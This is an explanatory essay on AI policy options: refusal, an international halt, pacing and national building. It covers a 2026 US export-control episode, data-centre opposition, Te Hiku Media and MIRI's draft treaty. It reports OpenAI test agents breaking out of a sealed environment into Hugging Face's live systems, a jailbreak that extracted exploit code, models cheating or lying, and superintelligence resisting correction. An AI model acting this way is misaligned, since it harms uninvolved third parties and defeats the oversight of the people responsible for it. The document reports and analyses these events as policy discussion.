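# Whether societies should resist powerful AI or build it

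## The choice, the options and two events of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train these models, and everyone else uses them on terms those companies and their governments set. Governments, towns, employers and developers have to decide whether to keep the technology out, try to stop or slow its development, or build it.

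Their answers depend partly on what they expect AI to become. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They think it may come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Others expect something more like electricity or cloud computing, and worry about price, jobs and security of supply.

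The debate also tends to merge two questions: whether anybody should develop powerful AI at all, and whether a given society should take part if others develop it regardless. For example, a government may believe the world would be safer without superintelligence and still pay for a national model because it expects the United States and China to carry on. Another may welcome AI but prefer to buy it rather than build it.

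Much of the argument for national AI concerns only the second question. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) reasons that a country needs its own frontier system if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too volatile a supplier. Leicht doubts these premises, but someone could accept the whole argument and still wish that nobody had such systems. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, says no to the second question because of the cost rather than the danger. In Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, she doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race, and adds that talk of racing suits the people who develop the technology.

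The link between the two questions depends on a prediction about how other societies will respond to one society's restraint. If they change what they do, refusing to take part also helps settle whether the technology gets built. Otherwise, the refusal affects only the society that refuses.

### The options and who has them

| Option | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to use, buy, host or develop AI, wholly or in a chosen domain | Any state, community, company or institution, for itself |
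| Halt | An agreed stop to AI development above a stated level of capability or compute | No one alone; the United States and China would both have to agree |
| Pacing | Slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up | A developer for its own models, or a government for its own developers; slowing the whole field takes rivals too |
| Building at the frontier | Training models that match the best in the world | American and Chinese companies now; possibly a large coalition of other states |
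| Building short of the frontier | Running, adapting or training less capable models under domestic control | Many states, to different degrees |

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China producer states, because they host the frontier developers, and call all other countries dependent states. A producer state has the widest choice, because it can order its own companies to slow down and decide which foreigners may use their models. But it cannot halt development alone, because the other producer state could continue.

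A dependent state can refuse foreign AI, buy it, bargain over it or build a substitute, but it cannot stop a training run in California. To bargain, it must have something that others need and that it can withhold. Some middle powers, meaning economically substantial states other than the United States and China, have a little of this leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points to the lithography systems, memory chips and production equipment that American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises those countries not to treat them as a means of pressure.

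Domestic capacity is the set of models, compute, data, skills and institutions that a country controls and can use without another state's permission. Sovereign AI is the policy aim of having this capacity, though its advocates disagree about how much of it a country must own. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to do work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that smaller states can control inference, deployment, data and governance, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year and may rise as much as three and a half times. Such states can start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Leicht thinks that if the worst expectations about American reliability prove right, anything short of the frontier is "sovereignty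 theatre".

Communities have less influence, though sometimes more direct control. A town may be able to turn away a data centre, and a school or hospital can decline a tool, but none of them decides whether the model exists. Developers can slow their own training, hold a model back or publish its weights, choices that most states lack. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, defends building at the frontier by arguing that a careful and successful developer leads its rivals to adopt safer practices, an idea known as a race to the top. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing across the industry.

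The parties making these arguments stand to gain from them. Anthropic sells the AI it builds. Nolan writes that Mistral, the French developer many Europeans are counting on, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors just as politicians called for European models. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that even developers' warnings about dangerous capabilities may serve as publicity in a business that needs enormous amounts of capital. Interested parties can still be right, but their claims need outside evidence.

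### Where the compute is

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is scarce and very unevenly distributed. Nolan, citing the research firm Epoch AI, reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski give the same share for the computing power behind frontier systems. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's decline, puts the US share at 80% and Europe's at 5%. If all these figures were right, China would have about 10%, and the rest of the world would share the remaining 5%.

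That sum mixes estimates that may not measure the same thing, so the Chinese figure in particular is rough. Shares also depend on the method of counting. An American company's data centre in Europe, for example, is European by location but American by ownership. A country can also possess processors without fully controlling them. Japan's Noetra project, a consortium that develops models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings notes will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

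A state can both produce AI and depend on other countries for it, as South Korea does. Its science ministry, which has a national programme to promote, counts eight notable Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. Brookings rates the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

Until June 2026, the danger of dependence was mostly theoretical. That month, the United States government caused two of the world's most capable models to become unavailable in a single evening, to both allies and Americans.

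Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce.

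Accounts of the letter differ. Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) describes an instruction to shut the models down for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend their access. The operative sentence, which Bloomberg published and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no licence that evening, so the immediate effect was that of a ban.

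Most reports use the phrase "foreign national", which is also too broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The rule did apply to people inside the country, including Anthropic staff.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order itself was narrower than the shutdown, and a company able to sort its users might have kept serving Americans while the rest of the world waited. Dependent states should therefore not be reassured that Americans were cut off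 as well.

Reports also conflict on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg found no stated basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said he cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Both reports can be true, because Lutnick named the category of risk that the second rule requires but did not set out the facts that put these models in it.

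The legal basis was new and doubtful. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers, but they never receive the model. The best reply the Harvard essay can find for the government is distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers, but the essay finds this reply weak. No court has ruled on whether the government has this power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued but dropped its case once access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

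According to Anthropic, the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that every one it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market flotation, which gave it a strong reason to play down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

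Officials have published little of their own evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and that this kind of letter needed no review by other departments. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Whether this dispute influenced Lutnick can only be inferred.

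The losses were small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, calls the disruption minimal. IO+, in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), doubts that any European company had yet built its business on the models. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Cyber defenders had more to lose. The European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days earlier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and India had just gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*.

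Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic then restored that model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about extending access to them.

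In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

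Cody reads the reversal as a sign that Washington could not sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The evidence for this is thin. The controls ended after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made commitments, so we cannot infer from the reversal alone which consideration moved the government. Other models could match the particular demonstration in the Amazon report, but that is little evidence that they were comparable on harder tasks. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it achieved the most serious form of exploitation on none of them, while the best closed models, running without their usual safeguards, averaged about twenty.

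The episode shows dependent states that the American government can get a commercial model withdrawn from its allies within hours, without consulting them. Washington may not have meant to put pressure on anyone. Leicht thinks the allies were collateral damage in a domestic cybersecurity matter, and so powerless that Washington did not seriously consider the effect on them. He still believes they can build leverage and secure access deals, though not that this will work in every scenario. The episode also does not prove that domestic models would have filled the gap. Europe had none at that level, and the older Claude models customers could turn to were also under American jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the danger but say it lies in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

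### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The second event concerns the developers' control over their own systems. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that during a test its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use.

OpenAI was measuring how well its most capable models could attack computer systems. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was sealed off. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models then obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users.

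The German Marshall Fund describes agents that broke out of a sealed testing environment, and sees this as a clear sign that AI urgently needs stricter guardrails and standards. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue.

Woodward and Rogoyski object that talk of rogue models moves the blame from people to machines. In their view, OpenAI's staff switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. The models then followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system.

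Even if people are to blame, the models' behaviour still matters. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge this in general terms, saying that a system that pursues an objective without understanding what its operator intends will take any available route, including ones the operator would have forbidden. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, similarly warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets ambiguity. The barriers clearly failed, and the models reached the live systems of a company outside the test.

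People who want to halt or slow AI development can fairly cite this as a loss of control at a leading company during a test meant to measure danger. It does not show how models on sale would behave, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right that the models were following their instructions, it also does not show a lasting aim to escape human control.

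The intrusion also bears on the other options. Hugging Face was attacked even though it had no part in the test. A town or state that refuses AI is similarly exposed to a failure in someone else's laboratory, because refusal limits its own use of AI but does not protect its networks. Building AI does not remove that exposure either, and every new frontier developer adds another place where containment can fail. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. They add that regulators have concentrated on the terms on which companies release models to the public, while this failure happened before any release.

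## Refusing AI in workplaces, communities and public institutions

People who refuse AI usually begin by denying that its arrival is inevitable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that a small group of people decides what AI systems to build and how, and could choose not to build them. She told a Carnegie Council podcast that the public and its leaders have instead come to treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change.

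Dignum also asks who gains from the belief that AI is coming whatever governments do. Governments that hold this belief will deal only with AI's consequences and leave the earlier decisions to companies. Those companies are raising sums she doubts they can ever repay, including some public money and pension savings. Money invested in AI can't be spent on something else, so she regards the investment as a choice too.

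People choose to build AI, but that does not mean any particular group can stop them. When many companies and governments make the choice separately, a single town may have almost no power to change it. Advocates of refusal therefore have to show that the people affected control something developers or employers need, and they point to labour, data, land, purchases and consent.

### What people can withhold

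Withholding labour hurts an employer only if replacements are hard to find, so it works best when a whole profession acts together. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) cites the American Institute of Architects, which since 2020 has forbidden members to design execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. It adopted the rule 17 years after the architect Raphael Sperry began a campaign over prison design. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. But an employer loses less from a walkout as AI gets better at the workers' jobs, so workers have the most bargaining power before it is good enough to replace them.

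People who own data have power when that data is scarce. One person who withdraws a few web pages from a training set of billions has almost no effect, but the speakers of a small language may hold most of the good recordings of it. Control over land also gives communities power, because a data centre needs a particular site with electricity, water and usually local permission, which a council can refuse.

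Buyers can refuse AI on their own. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, said in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and a colleague were in charge, according to Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*. DC commissions its own comics, so this protects its artists without anyone else's cooperation, though the AI industry loses only one customer. Public bodies can do more because they buy on behalf of everyone they serve. More than 20 American cities and states have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, according to Prospect, although some later reversed those decisions. In one case, a $5.5 million system wrongly matched Robert Williams, a Black man, to blurry footage of a shop theft, and police in Michigan held him for 30 hours.

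Consent is the weakest of these forms of pressure because it depends on having an alternative. Ragnet (2026), a researcher at New York University, has seen consent lose its meaning in crises, when people desperately need the service. People whose credit is scored by software without their agreement have no chance to refuse. In Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, she found communities that neither accepted nor rejected AI outright. Traditional authorities set rules for collecting voice data, and women's health committees decided who could see a system's outputs. She calls this appropriation on the community's terms, and adds that not everyone has the power to set terms.

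### The Luddites and their modern admirers

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to Lancashire's cotton weavers and Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand. The knitters objected to employers who used stocking frames to make cheap, inferior stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship and cut piece rates. They accepted the frames themselves, which knitters had worked on for generations. The croppers were closer to the popular image of the Luddite, since they wanted to keep out machines that did their work.

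The Luddites gained little. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a time. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. After raiders wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory at Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon.

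Brian Merchant, an American journalist, retells this history in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) as a dispute over who would control the machines. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) applies his reading to AI. It asks journalists to stop describing AI as a race, since ordinary people never agreed to join one. It also argues that legislators should regulate how employers and public services use AI as well as how companies develop it, with rules on where employers may monitor workers and where software may replace a human decision-maker. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are among its donors, but the argument conflicts with their commercial interests.

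Merchant's reading fits the knitters well but the croppers less well. The story is discouraging as a guide to tactics, because the Luddites were skilled and organised and still lost. Their admirers can reply that most Luddites had no vote and that the law forbade them to form unions. Workers in today's democracies have both rights, so they can make the same demands without breaking machines.

### Refusal as the start of another project

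Chelsea Barabas, a scholar of technology and justice, treats refusal as the first step towards different work. She writes that "refusal is a beginning that starts with an end." As a doctoral student at MIT, she was on a team that hoped to improve the algorithms used in pre-trial detention, which predict how a defendant will behave and recommend whether the court should release them.

Community organisers persuaded her that a more accurate prediction would still treat the person in custody as the problem. So the team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. Prospect, which describes the project, does not report that any judge decided differently as a result.

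The usual objection to this kind of refusal is harm reduction. If conscientious architects will not design prisons, less conscientious ones will, and prisoners will be worse off. Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer and organiser in Illinois, replies that people who want to abolish an unjust system but cannot yet do so should shrink it as far as they can. On this view, a fairer algorithm or a kinder prison helps keep the system going.

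Which side is right depends on what the institution would do without the improvement. Refusing to build a better algorithm protects defendants if it would lead courts to detain people they would otherwise have released. If the courts would detain the same number anyway, refusal only leaves the courts with a worse algorithm.

However, some systems do harm that greater accuracy would not prevent. *Automating Inequality*, a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, describes a program in Los Angeles that matched homeless people to housing. It encouraged them to disclose dependence on illegal drugs, because this made them more eligible for help, but the police could easily see the records. If someone then went to jail, the program recorded them as securely housed and counted their case as a success.

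### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, combined refusal with building on a larger scale. It belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, as Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains. The available speech recognition programs did not work for the language, and building one that did would require many hours of recordings matched to written text.

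The broadcaster Te Hiku would not give its recordings to outside technology companies and instead asked Māori speakers to contribute to its own collection. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases aloud. This produced over 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partially labelled audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It then used DeepSpeech, an open-source program, to build the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori, as *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes. Te Hiku's reported accuracy has since reached 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

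The new recordings came with a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, which allows Te Hiku to use them only for the benefit of the Māori people. An ordinary open licence would have let any company train a commercial product on them. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, similarly chose not to release a synthetic Māori voice model publicly. He began talks with three iwi about becoming its guardians because he thought his university should not have that role.

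Te Hiku controls the recordings and the terms of their use, but its work also depends on outside money and software. The New Zealand government awarded it $13 million in 2019 for a wider language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Te Hiku also uses a software toolkit from NVIDIA, the American chip company, which has an obvious interest in publicising a success with its products.

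Other groups could copy this only under similar conditions. Te Hiku held scarce material, its community trusted it enough to add more, and the task needed far less computing power than a frontier model. Novelists who write in English lack this leverage over a developer that can train on millions of other books. The licence also cannot prevent a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere on the internet. But Te Hiku did get the tool it wanted, one that served its own community on its own terms.

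### Opposition to data centres

The largest current campaign of refusal in the United States is against data centres. Residents object to their demand for electricity and water, their noise and their effect on household bills. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The quarterly figure fell to $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months, according to Fortune (2026).

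The dollar totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and they come from a firm that sells reports on the risk. They may also include projects that nobody would have built anyway. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data-centre construction, complains that developers and landowners announce sites based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing or equipment orders.

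Opponents of data centers have won some clear victories. In Prince William County, Virginia, the county board had approved the Digital Gateway, a complex of 37 buildings beside a Civil War battlefield. The project ended three years later when the last developer gave up a court fight, according to E&E News' *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital*. In Utah, where many residents paid $15 each to object to a water transfer, the developer of a project nearly three times the size of Manhattan cut its plans in half, a retreat described in Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

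State governments have also moved to restrict data centres. Maine came within one vote in its House of imposing a statewide ban. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, 2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told his environmental regulator not to issue permits to data-centre projects while the state reviewed their effect on the grid.

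Voters in ten states went further on 3 November 2026, favouring new limits in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Piqua banned all data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Some places now act before they have a specific proposal to reject. Independence County, Arkansas, did so when it adopted a moratorium until 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

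All this has so far had little effect on the total computing power due to come into service. SemiAnalysis compared local moratoria with the records of thousands of projects, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The firm found about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with moratoria, but judged only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, likely to be late. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts of new American capacity it expects in 2027.

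A moratorium usually stops a council from accepting new applications but leaves existing approvals alone. It may also expire before a developer needs the permit, or not cover the land where the developer plans to build. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they affect almost no planned data-centre capacity. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, which put the project outside the city's moratorium.

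The small SemiAnalysis figure and the large Data Center Watch totals are compatible. SemiAnalysis counted only delays caused by moratoria, and left out the Texas permit pause. Data Center Watch also counts projects that developers withdrew or councils rejected. Many of those were at an early stage, and SemiAnalysis expects such projects to open in 2028 or later, if at all. Opponents may therefore have reduced construction at the end of the decade while having little effect on the data centers that open next year.

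It is less clear whether refused projects move elsewhere. Archie Hall, a reporter for *The Economist* who visited Michigan and Ohio, guesses that local resistance affects where companies build more than whether they build. Towns seem to expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. But none of the published totals show where refused projects went next, so Hall's guess is unconfirmed. If he is right, each town that refuses protects itself but passes the problem to a neighbour. Owners of existing data centres gain either way, since they face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

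Many of the objectors oppose specific effects of data centres rather than AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, separates complaints that a developer can meet by changing its design, such as those about water and emissions, from "societal objections" that it cannot. A resident who fears a higher electricity bill may accept a data centre that pays for its own power supply, but one who fears that AI will eliminate jobs will not accept it on those terms.

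Supporters of data centre construction say that local refusals hurt the country. President Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". In La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a pro-industry advocacy coalition, compares the centres to railways and highways. Neither statement specifies what a particular town would gain. Local opposition in Pennsylvania has halted or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects, and residents question tax breaks for sites that create few permanent jobs, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

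### Objections to refusal

In their Undark essay, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu of the Santa Fe Institute support the modern Luddites but oppose abstaining from AI. They argue that people who avoid AI leave it to those who already use it. Better-off students get help from it with college essays and foreign languages, and a poorer community that abstains loses that help without stopping anyone else from using AI. Its members also become easier to mislead, because they never learn where the systems fail.

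Moore and Ogbunu compare abstinence from AI with abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective or even counterproductive. The comparison fits advice to individuals better than it fits collective decisions, because a county can enforce a ban on a building, while a teacher who recommends abstinence cannot control what pupils do later.

Their main proposal is more persuasive. They want public experts, independent of the companies, who can test AI for accuracy and fairness and help communities decide "when, where, how, and if to use it". The work of Barabas and Te Hiku supports this, since neither could have built an alternative without technical skill. But understanding a system does not oblige anyone to adopt it. A hospital can have its own specialists test a diagnostic program and then decline to buy it.

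A second objection is that refusal does not affect the companies at the frontier. *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* makes this argument. It was written by Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures, a collective that uses AI in its own experiments and so has an interest in defending that use. Several of its members have lived in the Global South. The collective agrees with Dignum that AI is not inevitable, but says that individuals choosing not to use AI does not interrupt the momentum behind it. It argues that the worst harms come from military partnerships and from companies that own the computing infrastructure, and that these harms would continue even if the public stopped using chatbots tomorrow.

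This is a strong argument against relying on personal boycotts, but a weaker one against refusal by institutions, because police forces and hospitals are the kind of customer the collective says matters. Opponents of data centres are also trying to block something developers need, but SemiAnalysis says its construction forecast has barely moved in a year. The evidence so far supports refusal much more as a way for a community to control its own affairs than as a way to slow frontier development. Slowing every frontier developer at once would take an agreement between governments.

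The collective also argues that when campaigners shame everyone who uses AI by questioning their integrity, people keep using it but stop talking about it. The campaigners then lose potential allies, and nobody can see where AI relieves people of other burdens. The collective offers no figures on hidden use, but people commonly hide what their colleagues condemn. It also suspects that some professionals who condemn AI on moral grounds are defending their own status. It respects conscientious objectors and asks them to respect its choice in return.

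People can resist AI without shaming those who use it. Campaigners against data centres, for example, put pressure on developers and councils and don't ask anyone to give up chatbots. Chris Borick, a political scientist at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, has noted that Trump supporters and liberals stand side by side at local meetings on the issue.

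## Stopping frontier development by international agreement

The case for a worldwide halt rests on the technical claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape its makers' control. If so, it would matter little which country built it or how carefully. A country that stayed out of the race would be in as much danger as the winner, so the only protection would be for nobody to build a superintelligence.

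In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why they doubt that developers could control a superintelligence. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades and is funded by donations, largely from people who share its fears. Developers train a model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can interpret those numbers well enough to explain a particular choice, or edit them to give the model a chosen goal. Users can still persuade today's models to ignore their safeguards, and the models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling a system far cleverer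 than its developers would be harder than solving these problems. They expect developers to get only one attempt, because such a system could stop people from correcting it.

Supporters of an agreement don't claim to have proved that powerful AI would be catastrophic, but argue that a modest probability is enough to justify stopping. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nuclear regulators reject risks hundreds of times smaller. But the survey answers are personal judgements about a technology that doesn't exist, and most respondents gave a figure below 10%.

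If the technical claim is wrong and a superintelligence would obey its owner, it would matter a great deal who the owner was, and governments would have a reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race would be self-defeating even for a government that wants a decisive military advantage. According to the paper, the beliefs that make superintelligence attractive to such a government also imply a higher risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy.

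### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded his own AI company the same year.

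Campaigners then turned to treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on training, an emergency hotline, protection for whistleblowers and a promise to share the benefits of safe AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Unlike the first letter, which had asked companies to hold back for a fixed period, the statement set conditions that might never be met.

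The statement is a petition and binds no government. When MIRI published its draft in November 2025, Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing rather than a halt.

### What the MIRI draft requires

MIRI has written the most detailed plan for a halt, a draft international agreement from November 2025 with fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. An earlier, less detailed version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares. The drafters of that version admitted that they were not well versed in international law.

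The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first and perhaps only members of an Executive Council, which would act only when all its members agree. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

The main limits apply to training. The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.

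| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, approved techniques only |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Anything above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars |

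The upper limit is low enough that frontier training would stop at once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the limit allows, and MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the safe course is to brake early because the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

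Governments have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every member would have to find each cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and place it in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

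The figure of 16 is based on how long a run would take. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that the draft does not restrict, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could restrict training by allowing only slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work that an operator declares. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips might eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take two to five years to develop. Chips that inspectors cannot verify would have to stay switched off.

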